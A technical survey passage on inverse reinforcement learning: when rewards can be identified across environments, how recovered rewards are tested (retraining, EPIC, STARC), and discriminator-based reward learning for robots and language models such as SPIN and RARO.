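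They also compare what a type of data leaves undetermined with what an application needs. The same data can be enough for one use of a reward but not for another. For example, an unknown potential-shaping term is harmless if the reward will only be used to train a policy under the same dynamics and discount, but it may make the reward unusable if the dynamics will change.

### What a second environment adds

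Adding demonstrations from the swapped wiring would distinguish the possible rewards in the two-room problem. After the swap, an expert who likes the right room presses red 71% of the time, while one who likes the blue button keeps pressing blue. Together, the two sets of demonstrations determine all four rewards, one for each combination of room and button, up to a shared constant. AIRL's state-only assumption is then unnecessary, because this works even if the true reward depends on both the room and the button.

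Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a rank condition for when two environments are different enough, assuming both experts' policies are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the condition does not guarantee transfer when only demonstrations are available, because two environments can satisfy it while being almost the same.

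The button example shows how bad this can get. Let k be how much more the right room is worth than the left, and m a bonus for pressing blue. With the original wiring, the log odds of pressing blue are m + 0.9k. If each button instead leads to the wrong room with probability ε, they are m + 0.9(1 − 2ε)k. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.8εk, so k is the difference divided by 1.8ε. Suppose the true values are k = 1 and m = 0, with 1,000 recorded button presses in each environment.

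| Second environment | Standard error of k |
|---|---|
| Buttons fully swapped (ε = 1) | 0.05 |
| Buttons wrong 5% of the time (ε = 0.05) | 1.1 |

With exact policies, either environment would be enough. With 1,000 presses, the faulty buttons leave an error larger than k itself.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the difference between dynamics by the angles between the sets of shaping terms that each allows. They prove that a reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if those angles are large enough relative to the errors in learning. They also show that one expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. In the two-room example, when the buttons are wrong 5% of the time, an agent with the button-based reward presses blue 71% of the time, compared with 69% under the true reward.

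An engineer who can choose where to collect demonstrations can need far fewer of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects environments for the information they are likely to give about the reward. On 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three possible goals, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the quality that required 100 when the expert worked through the mazes in turn.

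The method often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. In an open maze like this, an entropy-regularised expert wanders uniformly, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. This inference depends on the expert being exactly as random as the model assumes. A person in an unsolvable maze might sit down or test the walls, and the method would infer a preference for the squares where they did so.

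Researchers can also vary the task instead of the dynamics. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) learn a single reward over abstract states from behaviour in two or more versions of a task, aiming to reuse it in new versions.

### Feasible reward sets

A program can keep every reward that fits the expert's behaviour instead of picking one. If the expert is assumed to be optimal, this feasible reward set contains every reward under which no policy earns more than the expert. In the two-room example, an optimal expert always presses blue. If rewards depend only on the room, every reward that values the right room at least as highly as the left is feasible, including zero everywhere. With the entropy-regularised expert, the difference between the rooms' rewards could be narrowed to exactly 1 only because the expert's mistakes had a known form,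 and if that form is wrong, the value of 1 is wrong too.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to data in which no demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared bound ε on how far its return may fall below the best possible. The method keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its bound. In the theory, rewards are non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs, because otherwise shrinking the rewards could satisfy any bound.

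Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on state-action pairs outside the n that the others visited, and the bound on its suboptimality is below α/n. One reward that is then ruled out gives 1/n to each of those n pairs and 0 to all others. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short of optimal by α/n, which exceeds its bound. If the others visited 40 pairs and the new demonstrator spends half its time elsewhere, the result requires a bound below 0.5/40 = 0.0125.

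They also bound the most that the true optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. One guarantee applies when a weighted average of the demonstrators visits state-action pairs about as often as the optimal policy does. The other works even if every demonstrator is far from optimal, but it needs enough variety among them and nearly exact declared bounds.

Two drivers show why variety alone isn't enough. Junctions X and Y each make up half of their decisions, and a correct turn earns 0.5 while a wrong turn earns 0. One driver always turns correctly at X and wrongly at Y, and the other does the reverse. Both average 0.25, while perfect driving would average 0.5, so a bound of 0.25 on how far each falls short is exact. If the rewards for correct and wrong turns are swapped, both drivers still average 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. The swapped reward therefore satisfies both bounds,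 although it would make a new agent turn wrongly everywhere. Adding a third driver who turns correctly 80% of the time at both junctions, with a bound of 0.1, would rule out the swapped reward.

Even a worst case of zero doesn't identify a single reward. A constant reward satisfies any set of bounds, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to choose a useful one. They also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can have an error that stays fixed even on data for which the first guarantee is arbitrarily tight. This is partly because maximum likelihood can fit common mistakes as if they were preferences. Their experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

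### Goals or mistakes

The declared bounds have to come from outside the demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors, and an observer sees only the behaviour that the reward and planner produce together.

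Consider three explanations of someone who usually presses blue:

- The person likes the right room and plans sensibly.
- The person hates the right room and plans perversely, choosing as a sensible planner would with every reward negated.
- The person has no preferences, and the planner simply produces these button presses.

A second environment can remove the ambiguity due to shaping, but it can't show whether a person is maximising a reward or minimising its negative, because both produce the same behaviour under any dynamics. An agent that maximised the negated reward would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

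Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. The program for the perverse explanation is the program for the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is only slightly longer. The planner with no preferences just has to reproduce the behaviour, which every correct explanation must do anyway. A realistic account of human goals and biases contains more information than the behaviour alone, so a preference for short programs may even count against it.

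Requiring one planner to explain many people and tasks at once, on the grounds that people share many biases, makes it less attractive to memorise each person's behaviour separately. It doesn't help against the perverse planner, which needs the same two minus signs however many people it describes.

The more successful replies accept the argument and add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative" assumptions, which behaviour cannot supply. Maximum-entropy IRL makes such an assumption when it treats every departure from the optimum as noise. The bounds used by Kim and colleagues are a weaker assumption because they don't specify what form the mistakes take. A tight bound excludes the perverse planner, whose behaviour is close to the worst possible under its own reward, but setting the bound requires a judgement about how well the demonstrator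 achieves its goals.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to learn the planner from data. One version of their method uses tasks whose reward is already known. If a driver is known to want to get home quickly but always misses the same shortcut, the program can learn the bias from those trips and allow for it when inferring the purpose of other trips. This works only if the driver makes the same kinds of mistake on both sets of trips. Another version, for when no rewards are known, starts by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

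## Testing a recovered reward

Engineers can test whether a recovered reward is useful, even though demonstrations can't show how well an expert pursues its goals. The score of the policy trained alongside the reward is a poor test, because that policy learned from every earlier version of the reward. It may score well even if an untrained policy would learn nothing from the final version.

### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

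The most direct test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and measure that policy's return under the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) did this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using the maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. They averaged the new policies' returns over nine runs, and higher is better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, moved wall |
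|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preferences between trajectories | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, with actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but its frozen rewards were nearly useless for training a new policy, even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the movements of a trained policy but not for those of one that has just started training. This fits the forgetting that Luo and colleagues describe. The table is not a fair ranking of methods, because the preference-based reward was trained on labels generated from the true reward and so had better information than AIRL.

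The top row, where the policy trains on the true reward, is a control. A fresh policy can fail even with the right reward if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails. The true-reward run shows that the algorithm can solve this maze, but a learned reward could still have the right optimum and be harder to learn from.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, found a similar failure with a simulated robot arm. The task reward was known, and an AIRL-style method had to learn an extra reward for moving at a certain speed or with actions of a certain size. The agent trained during IRL learned this behaviour from 60,000 expert trajectories. A new agent trained on the frozen reward always completed the task but did not learn the behaviour, even with the same task and target. The set-up may explain part of the failure, because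 the learned reward's weight grew with the agent's success at the task during IRL but was at its full value from the start for the new agent.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward is right either. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The fresh policy correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B.

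### Changing the environment and retraining

The change to the environment must remove A for retraining to catch this error. Gleave and colleagues also describe two rewards in a small grid world that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward favours a detour away from a cliff and the other does not. A test with moved walls but no slipping could miss the difference, so the test's changes have to resemble those expected in use.

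Glazer and colleagues varied the task instead. They learned a speed reward on each of five tasks, then used each reward to train new agents on all five. Agents reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on the task the reward came from, but only 20% to 50% on the others. They report that learning one reward from many tasks at once solves this problem.

Transfer results also depend heavily on the implementation. State-only AIRL did badly on the moved-wall test in the table above, but almost as well as the true reward in Fu and colleagues' version of the test. A single published transfer score is therefore weak evidence about a method.

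### Comparing scores on good and bad trajectories

A much faster test is to score trajectories of known quality and check that the good ones score highest. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a coefficient that measures how closely two rewards agree in ranking a set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments takes too many resources. The paper argues that this tests the whole ranking, whereas a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest.

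However, an optimiser seeks the trajectories with the highest reward. Suppose a learned reward ranks 10,000 test trajectories perfectly but gives its highest score to a strange trajectory outside the test set. An agent trained on this reward may still learn the strange behaviour.

Potential shaping can also make a sound reward fail a test that ranks trajectories by return. Over a long discounted episode, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Suppose a good trajectory from start X has a return of 5 and a bad one from start Y has a return of 2. With Φ(X) = 10 and Φ(Y) = 0, the returns become −5 and 2, so the bad trajectory scores higher even though the optimal policy is the same. Comparing only trajectories with the same starting state avoids this.

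### EPIC

In simulation the true reward is usually known, so researchers can measure the learned reward's distance from it. Subtracting one reward from the other isn't enough, because shaping and rescaling change the numbers without changing the optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

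C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Shaping cancels out of C(R). The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. This distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that two rewards at distance zero are equivalent under EPIC but may not be identical.

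The choice of transitions matters a great deal. In the two-room problem, the true reward is higher for the right room, while the learned reward only penalises the red button. If the random states and actions are uniform, the standardised true reward is 0.45 for entering the right room and −0.45 for entering the left. The standardised learned reward is 0.45 for the blue button and −0.45 for the red.

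| Transitions in the comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible with the original wiring | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of room, button and next room | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible with the swapped wiring | −1 | 1 |

A test that used only data from the training environment would therefore give a perfect score to a reward that makes the agent do the opposite of what it should after the swap.

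Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to exploit this weakness. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, which is worth more than the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on expert transitions and 0.017 on random ones. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which reached the spot more often, the distance was 0.397. A fresh policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze, about as badly as policies trained on AIRL's rewards. On the mixture, the distances for the preference-based reward, state-only AIRL and AIRL with actions were 0.057, 0.404 and 0.894, which ranks these rewards in the same order as the scores of fresh policies trained on them.

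They also prove that acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one loses at most

16 K ‖R‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K limits how much likelier a transition can be under the two optimal policies than in the comparison data. The loss therefore goes to zero with the distance, but the bound is very loose. In a maze with 49 squares and five actions, K can be as large as 12,005 with uniform coverage. At a discount of 0.9, a distance of 0.001 then guarantees only that the loss is below about 1,900‖R‖, which is more than any policy could lose.

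A small distance from the reference reward doesn't always mean that a reward is useful for training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods that revise a reward over several rounds. The rank correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference and the resulting benchmark score was −0.08 in one group of tasks and +0.08 in the other. The rewards got better at training policies without getting closer to the reference. However, the comparison used only transitions from a competent policy, the kind of narrow coverage that misses Mirage.

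### STARC

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another weakness. EPIC's standard form includes jumps between states that no agent could make. A neural network has no training data for such jumps, so its outputs there can be badly wrong. The paper's own distance, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD, and propose a family of distances that avoids the problem. One version standardises a reward as

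c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under R, and the average is over the real dynamics. STARC then divides each standardised reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance ignores shaping, scale, and how a reward is spread over random outcomes, so it treats the ferry passenger's two rewards, which have the same average, as equivalent. They stop being equivalent if the ferry's punctuality changes, so a STARC distance applies only to the environment it was computed for. In the two-room problem, the button reward's distance is zero with the original wiring and the maximum with the swapped wiring.

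Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the most an agent can lose under the true reward by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as its current one. As a share of the whole range of achievable returns, this worst-case loss lies between two positive constant multiples of the STARC distance. EPIC has no such lower bound, so two rewards that rank all policies identically can still have a nonzero EPIC distance. The two constants in the STARC bounds can differ greatly, so a given distance doesn't precisely predict the loss.

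One study tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norms.

Distance estimates are less reliable in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90 instead of 0, because the calculation adds up absolute errors. The distance was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. These estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a learned reward at 0.9 could have been either perfect or mediocre. Anyone reporting such a distance should also report the value for a shaped copy of the true reward.

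Such distances require the true reward, so they are mainly useful on benchmarks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends them for offline evaluation when data with true rewards are available. Without a true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agrees. But methods that share an assumption can all make the same error, such as treating a habitual mistake as a preference.

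### V-IRL on random Gaussians

Freymuth and colleagues tested V-IRL on two simulated tasks with a known true reward. They drew 8,000 demonstrations per task directly from the distribution that this reward defines, so the maximum-entropy assumption held by construction.

Their main competitor was G-EIM (generative EIM), an adaptation of AIRL. It updates a mixture policy as EIM does, but uses the logit

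φₜ(x) = Rₜ(x) − log qₜ(x)

where qₜ is the current policy's density and the network Rₜ is the reward. G-EIM scores whole trajectories, which makes it closer to GAN-GCL than to the single-step AIRL of Fu and colleagues. Beating it says little about AIRL as people normally use it. The other competitor was plain EIM, with the log density of its policy as the reward.

In the random Gaussian task, the true reward is the log density of a two-dimensional mixture with 5 to 50 randomly placed and weighted peaks. Each method used a policy with either one or ten Gaussians, over five random seeds. Freymuth and colleagues measured the reverse KL divergence numerically, near the true data. They report that V-IRL compared favourably with both competitors and performed well as the number of peaks grew. The paper plots these results as curves, on a scale that runs to 15 nats, but doesn't tabulate the values.

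Freymuth and colleagues then trained fresh policies on the rewards from the ten-Gaussian runs, with one Gaussian for each peak in the target. For both V-IRL and G-EIM, the fresh policies fitted the target better than the policies learned alongside the rewards, so both rewards held information that those original policies lacked. The paper describes V-IRL's rewards as only slightly better overall, with less variation. All the curves fit on a scale that runs to 2.5 nats, so the gap between the two methods was modest at most.

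In this comparison, the fresh policies had up to five times as many Gaussians as the training policies. Fitting an equally large mixture directly to the demonstrations would be a useful control to test whether the reward adds anything. Freymuth and colleagues also used the best reward from each run and the best iteration of each fresh policy, which they could identify only because they knew the true distribution.

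### V-IRL on the grid walker

The grid walker is the five-step planning task with 32 equally good routes. Each step has length 1, and the walker chooses its angle. The true reward favours ending each step on the next of five vertical lines spaced 0.8 apart, so the walker has to move 0.6 up or down each time.

V-IRL and G-EIM both used policies with ten Gaussians during training, too few for each route to have its own. Freymuth and colleagues then froze the rewards and trained new policies with 25 Gaussians on them. The new policy trained on G-EIM's reward mostly followed routes that G-EIM's training policy had already found, while the one trained on V-IRL's reward also found new routes.

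To explain the difference, they scored the exact centres of all 32 routes and 100 random points, in five trials per method. V-IRL gave high scores to route centres whether or not its training policy had explored them. G-EIM gave clearly higher scores to the explored routes and failed to separate the unexplored ones from random points. The scores are normalised to run from 0 to 1 and appear in a chart without numerical values.

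G-EIM's failure on this test is striking, but the test is an easy one for V-IRL to pass. The random angles came from a range slightly wider than the routes use, and most of the resulting walks miss the lines badly. Under the true reward, a random point scores about 350 nats below a route centre on average. Near misses would be more informative. For instance, making the first step 0.1 radians too flat lowers the true reward by about 8 nats. The test also can't show whether V-IRL ranks good routes correctly, since all 32 are equally good.

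Here, "unexplored" routes are those the training policy missed. The demonstrations do cover them, since each route appears about 250 times in the 8,000 demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that V-IRL's reward can retain more of the demonstrations than its policy does. It doesn't test the obstacles that motivate the method, because none of the measured results involve a blocked route.

### Was it the sum or the kernel estimate?

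Freymuth and colleagues suspect that V-IRL's advantage comes from the kernel density estimate that supplies half of its comparison samples. G-EIM also draws samples from such an estimate, but the policy density in its logit weakens the training signal on routes the policy has missed.

No ablation separates the effect of the kernel estimate from that of the sum of discriminators. The two methods also differed in other ways, and an automatic search chose most of their settings separately.

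| Setting on the grid walker | V-IRL | G-EIM |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel bandwidth | 0.136 | 0.864 |
| Units per network layer | 256 | 64 |
| Policy updates per round | 63 | 5 (fixed in advance) |

The bandwidth alone could matter a lot. With V-IRL's bandwidth, a kernel estimate's log density would be on average about 12 nats lower at a random point than at a route centre. Used as the reward without any discriminators, this estimate would probably pass the test with random points. With G-EIM's bandwidth, the estimate gives a straight walk about twice the density of any of the 32 correct routes.

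Three more runs would help separate the explanations: V-IRL without the kernel samples, G-EIM with V-IRL's bandwidth, and the kernel estimate used alone as the reward. Until then, the evidence supports V-IRL as a complete system on these tasks, but not the claim that it works because of summing discriminators.

The evidence is also limited. It comes from a 2021 workshop paper with one two-dimensional task and one five-dimensional task, neither of which has step-by-step dynamics or random outcomes. No independent replication seems to have appeared since.

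### The follow-up on geometric descriptors

The same group moved to human demonstrations and robot arms in its 2022 paper on geometric descriptors. That paper adds no evidence for V-IRL, because its method, VIGOR, doesn't recover a reward and its experiments don't include V-IRL.

One of its baselines, an adaptation of D-REX, does freeze a reward. D-REX adds increasing amounts of noise to an imitation policy and trains a reward to rank the less noisy samples higher. On two reaching tasks, with six training and six test configurations and ten seeds, only VIGOR and this baseline consistently got close to both targets, but the baseline's policies often collapsed to one or two ways of doing the task. A reward can evidently rank good trajectories above bad ones without preserving the expert's variety, so a ranking test alone would be a poor check on V-IRL.

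The baseline was also very sensitive to its settings. Freymuth and colleagues attribute this to training the reward only once, so that any mistake in it carries over to the new policies. VIGOR can correct its discriminator as the policies change, but Freymuth and colleagues left recovering a reusable reward to future work.

### Loop-free IRL and current practice

In their September 2026 evaluation of LFIRL, Chen and colleagues combined several of these tests. They trained a fresh SAC policy on the recovered reward in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. For two harder manipulation tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and handling a pen, they checked whether the reward could separate balanced sets of high- and low-quality trajectories. They also measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on the same state-action pairs for all six tasks. They averaged each result over five runs.

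LFIRL ranked first on five of the six tasks by Pearson correlation and on five by rank correlation. Its average rank correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best competitor, a diffusion-based imitation method, and 0.74 for AIRL. The maze results show that such correlations can be poor predictors of how well a new agent will train.

| Maze | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Fresh policy's success rate |
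|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | 31% |

The large maze had the highest Pearson correlation and the lowest success rate. Larger mazes are harder to learn even with a perfect reward, so the success rate of an SAC agent trained on the true reward would show how much of the drop is due to the recovered reward.

These correlations also use the raw rewards, without first removing shaping as EPIC does. In the two-room problem, the raw correlation between the true reward and the button reward is zero across the four combinations of room and button, even though both rewards give the same optimal policy with the original wiring. Methods that recover a shaped reward, such as unrestricted AIRL, can therefore score badly on this measure and still train a good policy.

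Chen and colleagues also report that LFIRL's results depend on its settings. The method requires expert actions to outscore slightly altered ones by a set margin. In the U-shaped maze, halving the default margin cut the success rate from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut the rate to 61%. Someone with only demonstrations would have no success rate to use in choosing the margin.

Their fresh policies trained and acted in the original environments, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the rewards survive a change in dynamics.

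## Putting a recovered reward to use

A recovered reward is most useful when the task or the machine will change after training, such as when an obstacle blocks a familiar route. It can also help when an agent must learn more than the demonstrations show. For example, an expert's answer to a maths problem may leave out the working, so the agent has to find its own. Sometimes people want the reward itself, to learn what a trained model favours.

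If none of this applies, plain imitation is usually the better choice. It trains one model with a stable loss, whereas adversarial IRL alternates between two models that can destabilise each other. In AIRL's original benchmarks, GAIL imitated about as well without producing a usable reward. Several frozen rewards have also failed to train a new agent, even in the environment they were learned in.

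Engineers who only need to know how well a task is going can train a model to score progress directly. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) contrast IRL, which infers a reward that explains behaviour, with models that score progress from camera images. They recorded 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, with labels for the stages of each task and for mistakes. Their model learns a score that rises as the work advances and falls during a mistake. Engineers can use such a score to assess a robot that does the job differently from the demonstrator, but someone has to label the stages for each new task.

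Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. They trained language models in three ways on three tasks with known right answers. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, which is behaviour cloning for language models. The second was reinforcement learning with an exact checker as the reward. In the third, the reward came from a judge, a second language model that learns to tell reference answers from generated ones.

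| Task | Imitation | Exact checker | Learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Writing an arithmetic expression in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula from its text encoding | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The multiplication references contain only the final product, so a model that imitates them has to write seven or eight digits with no working. A model trained on a reward can do the working first, because the reward depends only on the answer. On the molecular task, imitation beat even training on the exact checker by 27 points, and Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less there. Imitation is the easiest of the three methods to try, so it makes sense to start with it and move to a learned reward only if imitation falls well short.

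### Legged robots

Roboticists often use discriminators in training. A legged robot that learns from human motion typically gets one reward for its task and another for style, based on a discriminator that compares its movements with recorded ones. Engineers first have to map the recordings onto the robot's body, and the mapped motion can include feet that slide or sink into the ground. The discriminator can then use these flaws to tell the recordings from the robot's own movements. Once it does this almost perfectly, its output no longer indicates how the robot could improve.

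*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the recordings with a second policy, trained alongside the first in the same simulator. The tracking policy follows the recorded motion as closely as the simulated physics allows, while the downstream policy learns the task. A single discriminator learns to tell their states apart, so its logit estimates log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_D(s)), where ρ_E(s) and ρ_D(s) are how often the tracking and downstream policies visit state s.

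In the derivation, the downstream policy receives its task reward plus β times this logit. The expected discounted sum of the logits equals −KL(ρ_D‖ρ_E)/(1 − γ), so maximising it moves the downstream policy towards the states the tracking policy visits. The tracking policy gets a corresponding reward for moving towards the downstream policy's states. If β is too large, the two policies can match each other without either performing its own task.

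On a real robot, the downstream policy kept the desired style while walking, recovered from disturbances, climbed obstacles of different heights and did a flip on command. These results support the discriminator as a training signal, but a frozen copy would make a poor reward. To see why, suppose each policy makes a single choice and the tracking policy stays fixed. The best downstream policy is then

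ρ_D ∝ ρ_E · exp(r_task/β)

and the final logit is −r_task/β plus a constant. A new robot trained on this logit alone would learn to avoid exactly what the task rewards.

### SPIN as a sum of discriminators

Sums of discriminators work well with language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the two together determine the next state. The probability of a whole response therefore depends only on the model's choices.

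Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN that fits this pattern. It starts from a model p₀ that has already learned to imitate a set of reference responses. In principle, each round has three steps:

1. The current model pₜ writes a response y′ to each prompt x in the data set.
2. A scoring function f learns to score the reference response y above y′, by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(f(x, y′) − f(x, y))).
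3. The next model maximises its average score minus λ times its KL divergence from pₜ.

The solution to the third step is

pₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ pₜ(y | x) · exp(fₜ₊₁(x, y)/λ)

This is V-IRL's update with a step weight of 1/λ. The loss compares pairs of responses instead of classifying single ones, but the ideal f is still the log density ratio log(p_data/pₜ), plus a constant for each prompt.

V-IRL needs a separate policy to sample from its running model. SPIN avoids this by restricting f to the form λ · log(p_θ/pₜ), where p_θ is itself a language model. Training the discriminator then produces the next model directly, so steps 2 and 3 become one. It follows that fₜ₊₁/λ = log pₜ₊₁ − log pₜ, and adding up T rounds gives

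(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T)/λ = (log p₁ − log p₀) + … + (log p_T − log p_{T−1}) = log p_T − log p₀

The sum of the discriminators is the log ratio of the last model to the first, because all the intermediate models cancel. A program can evaluate the sum by running two models, however many rounds there were.

The drawback of this economy is that SPIN's reward contains nothing that the final model doesn't, since log p₀ plus the sum is just log p_T. V-IRL's reward, by contrast, can retain routes that its sampling policy missed. Chen and colleagues also note that the exact product in SPIN's update may be a distribution that no single language model of the chosen kind can represent.

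They state that the process naturally converges to the reference distribution, but their theorem shows that this depends on λ. With a step weight of 1/λ, each exact round multiplies the model's log error by 1 − 1/λ, so the error grows if λ is below ½. Suppose the references give answer A 80% of the time and the model gives it 50%. With λ = ¼, the model would give A 99.6% of the time after one round and almost never after two. Each round in the experiments lasted only two epochs, which probably kept the steps much smaller.

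The 2024 experiments used a seven-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together 1.04. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark with a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. After one round, the model matched one trained on about 62,000 additional preference comparisons. More epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added at most about one point, and training longer within the first round didn't match the results of the second. Comparing the references with fresh samples from the improved model therefore seems to matter.

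The reference dialogues came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe the references as human-annotated, so the experiment moved one language model closer to the output of others. From the second round on, the comparison data also included responses from the previous round, so each logit is only approximately a ratio to the current model. The intermediate models still cancel, because the cancellation follows from the form of f. The reported results are all scores of the trained models, so they don't show whether the summed reward could train a new model.

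### A reward from two checkpoints

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained a model on a log ratio of this kind. They prove that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method. Without discounting, the fine-tuned model's log-probability for each token equals a reward plus a potential-based shaping term.

Log-probabilities alone make a poor reward, because they are never positive. Every extra token can only lower the total, so a model trained on them learns to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

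r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Four models trained on this reward won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned originals on three sets of instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. SPIN's models won 51% to 59%. Without the halfway checkpoint, the win rates were 40% to 51%.

Subtracting the checkpoint also changes what the reward favours. Suppose the model makes one choice, with a KL penalty of weight 1 that holds it near the final fine-tuned model. The optimal policy is then

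π(a) ∝ π_final(a) · π_final(a)/π_half(a)

which exaggerates whatever the second half of fine-tuning changed. If the probability of a correct answer rose from 60% to 70% in that half, it now rises to 78%. If the probability of some mistake rose from 10% to 15%, it goes to 22%. The win rates suggest that most of the late changes were improvements. But a reward that extrapolates the course of training is a different thing from the expert's own preferences, and it gives no reason to stop once the model matches the expert.

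### Learning to reason from answers alone

To imitate an answer that follows from unseen reasoning, a model would have to maximise the answer's total probability over every possible line of reasoning, and there are far too many to add up. A reward on the answer avoids this sum because it scores only the answer, however the model reasoned to reach it.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, take this approach with RARO. They start from the maximum-entropy gradient and use a language model that reasons in words as the critic. Training was unstable when the critic judged one answer at a time, and as the policy's answers approached the expert's, the critic did little better than chance. RARO therefore gives the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic labels one of them as the expert's or declares a tie.

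In the settings that worked best on a set of mathematics problems, the critic earned 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's and 0.55 for declaring a tie. A critic that is less than 55% sure therefore does better to declare a tie. The policy earned 1 if the critic picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie, so it got a steady reward instead of a random one when the two answers were equally good. One language model served as both critic and policy, and a replay buffer kept old answers in the critic's training data.

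| Task | Imitation | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers), 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath problems, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat the expert's, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

Before training, the models scored 2.0% on Countdown and 44.2% on DeepMath. RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with the checker on Countdown, but only 60% on DeepMath. This is probably because simple arithmetic is enough to check a Countdown answer, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the poetry results depend on its preferences.

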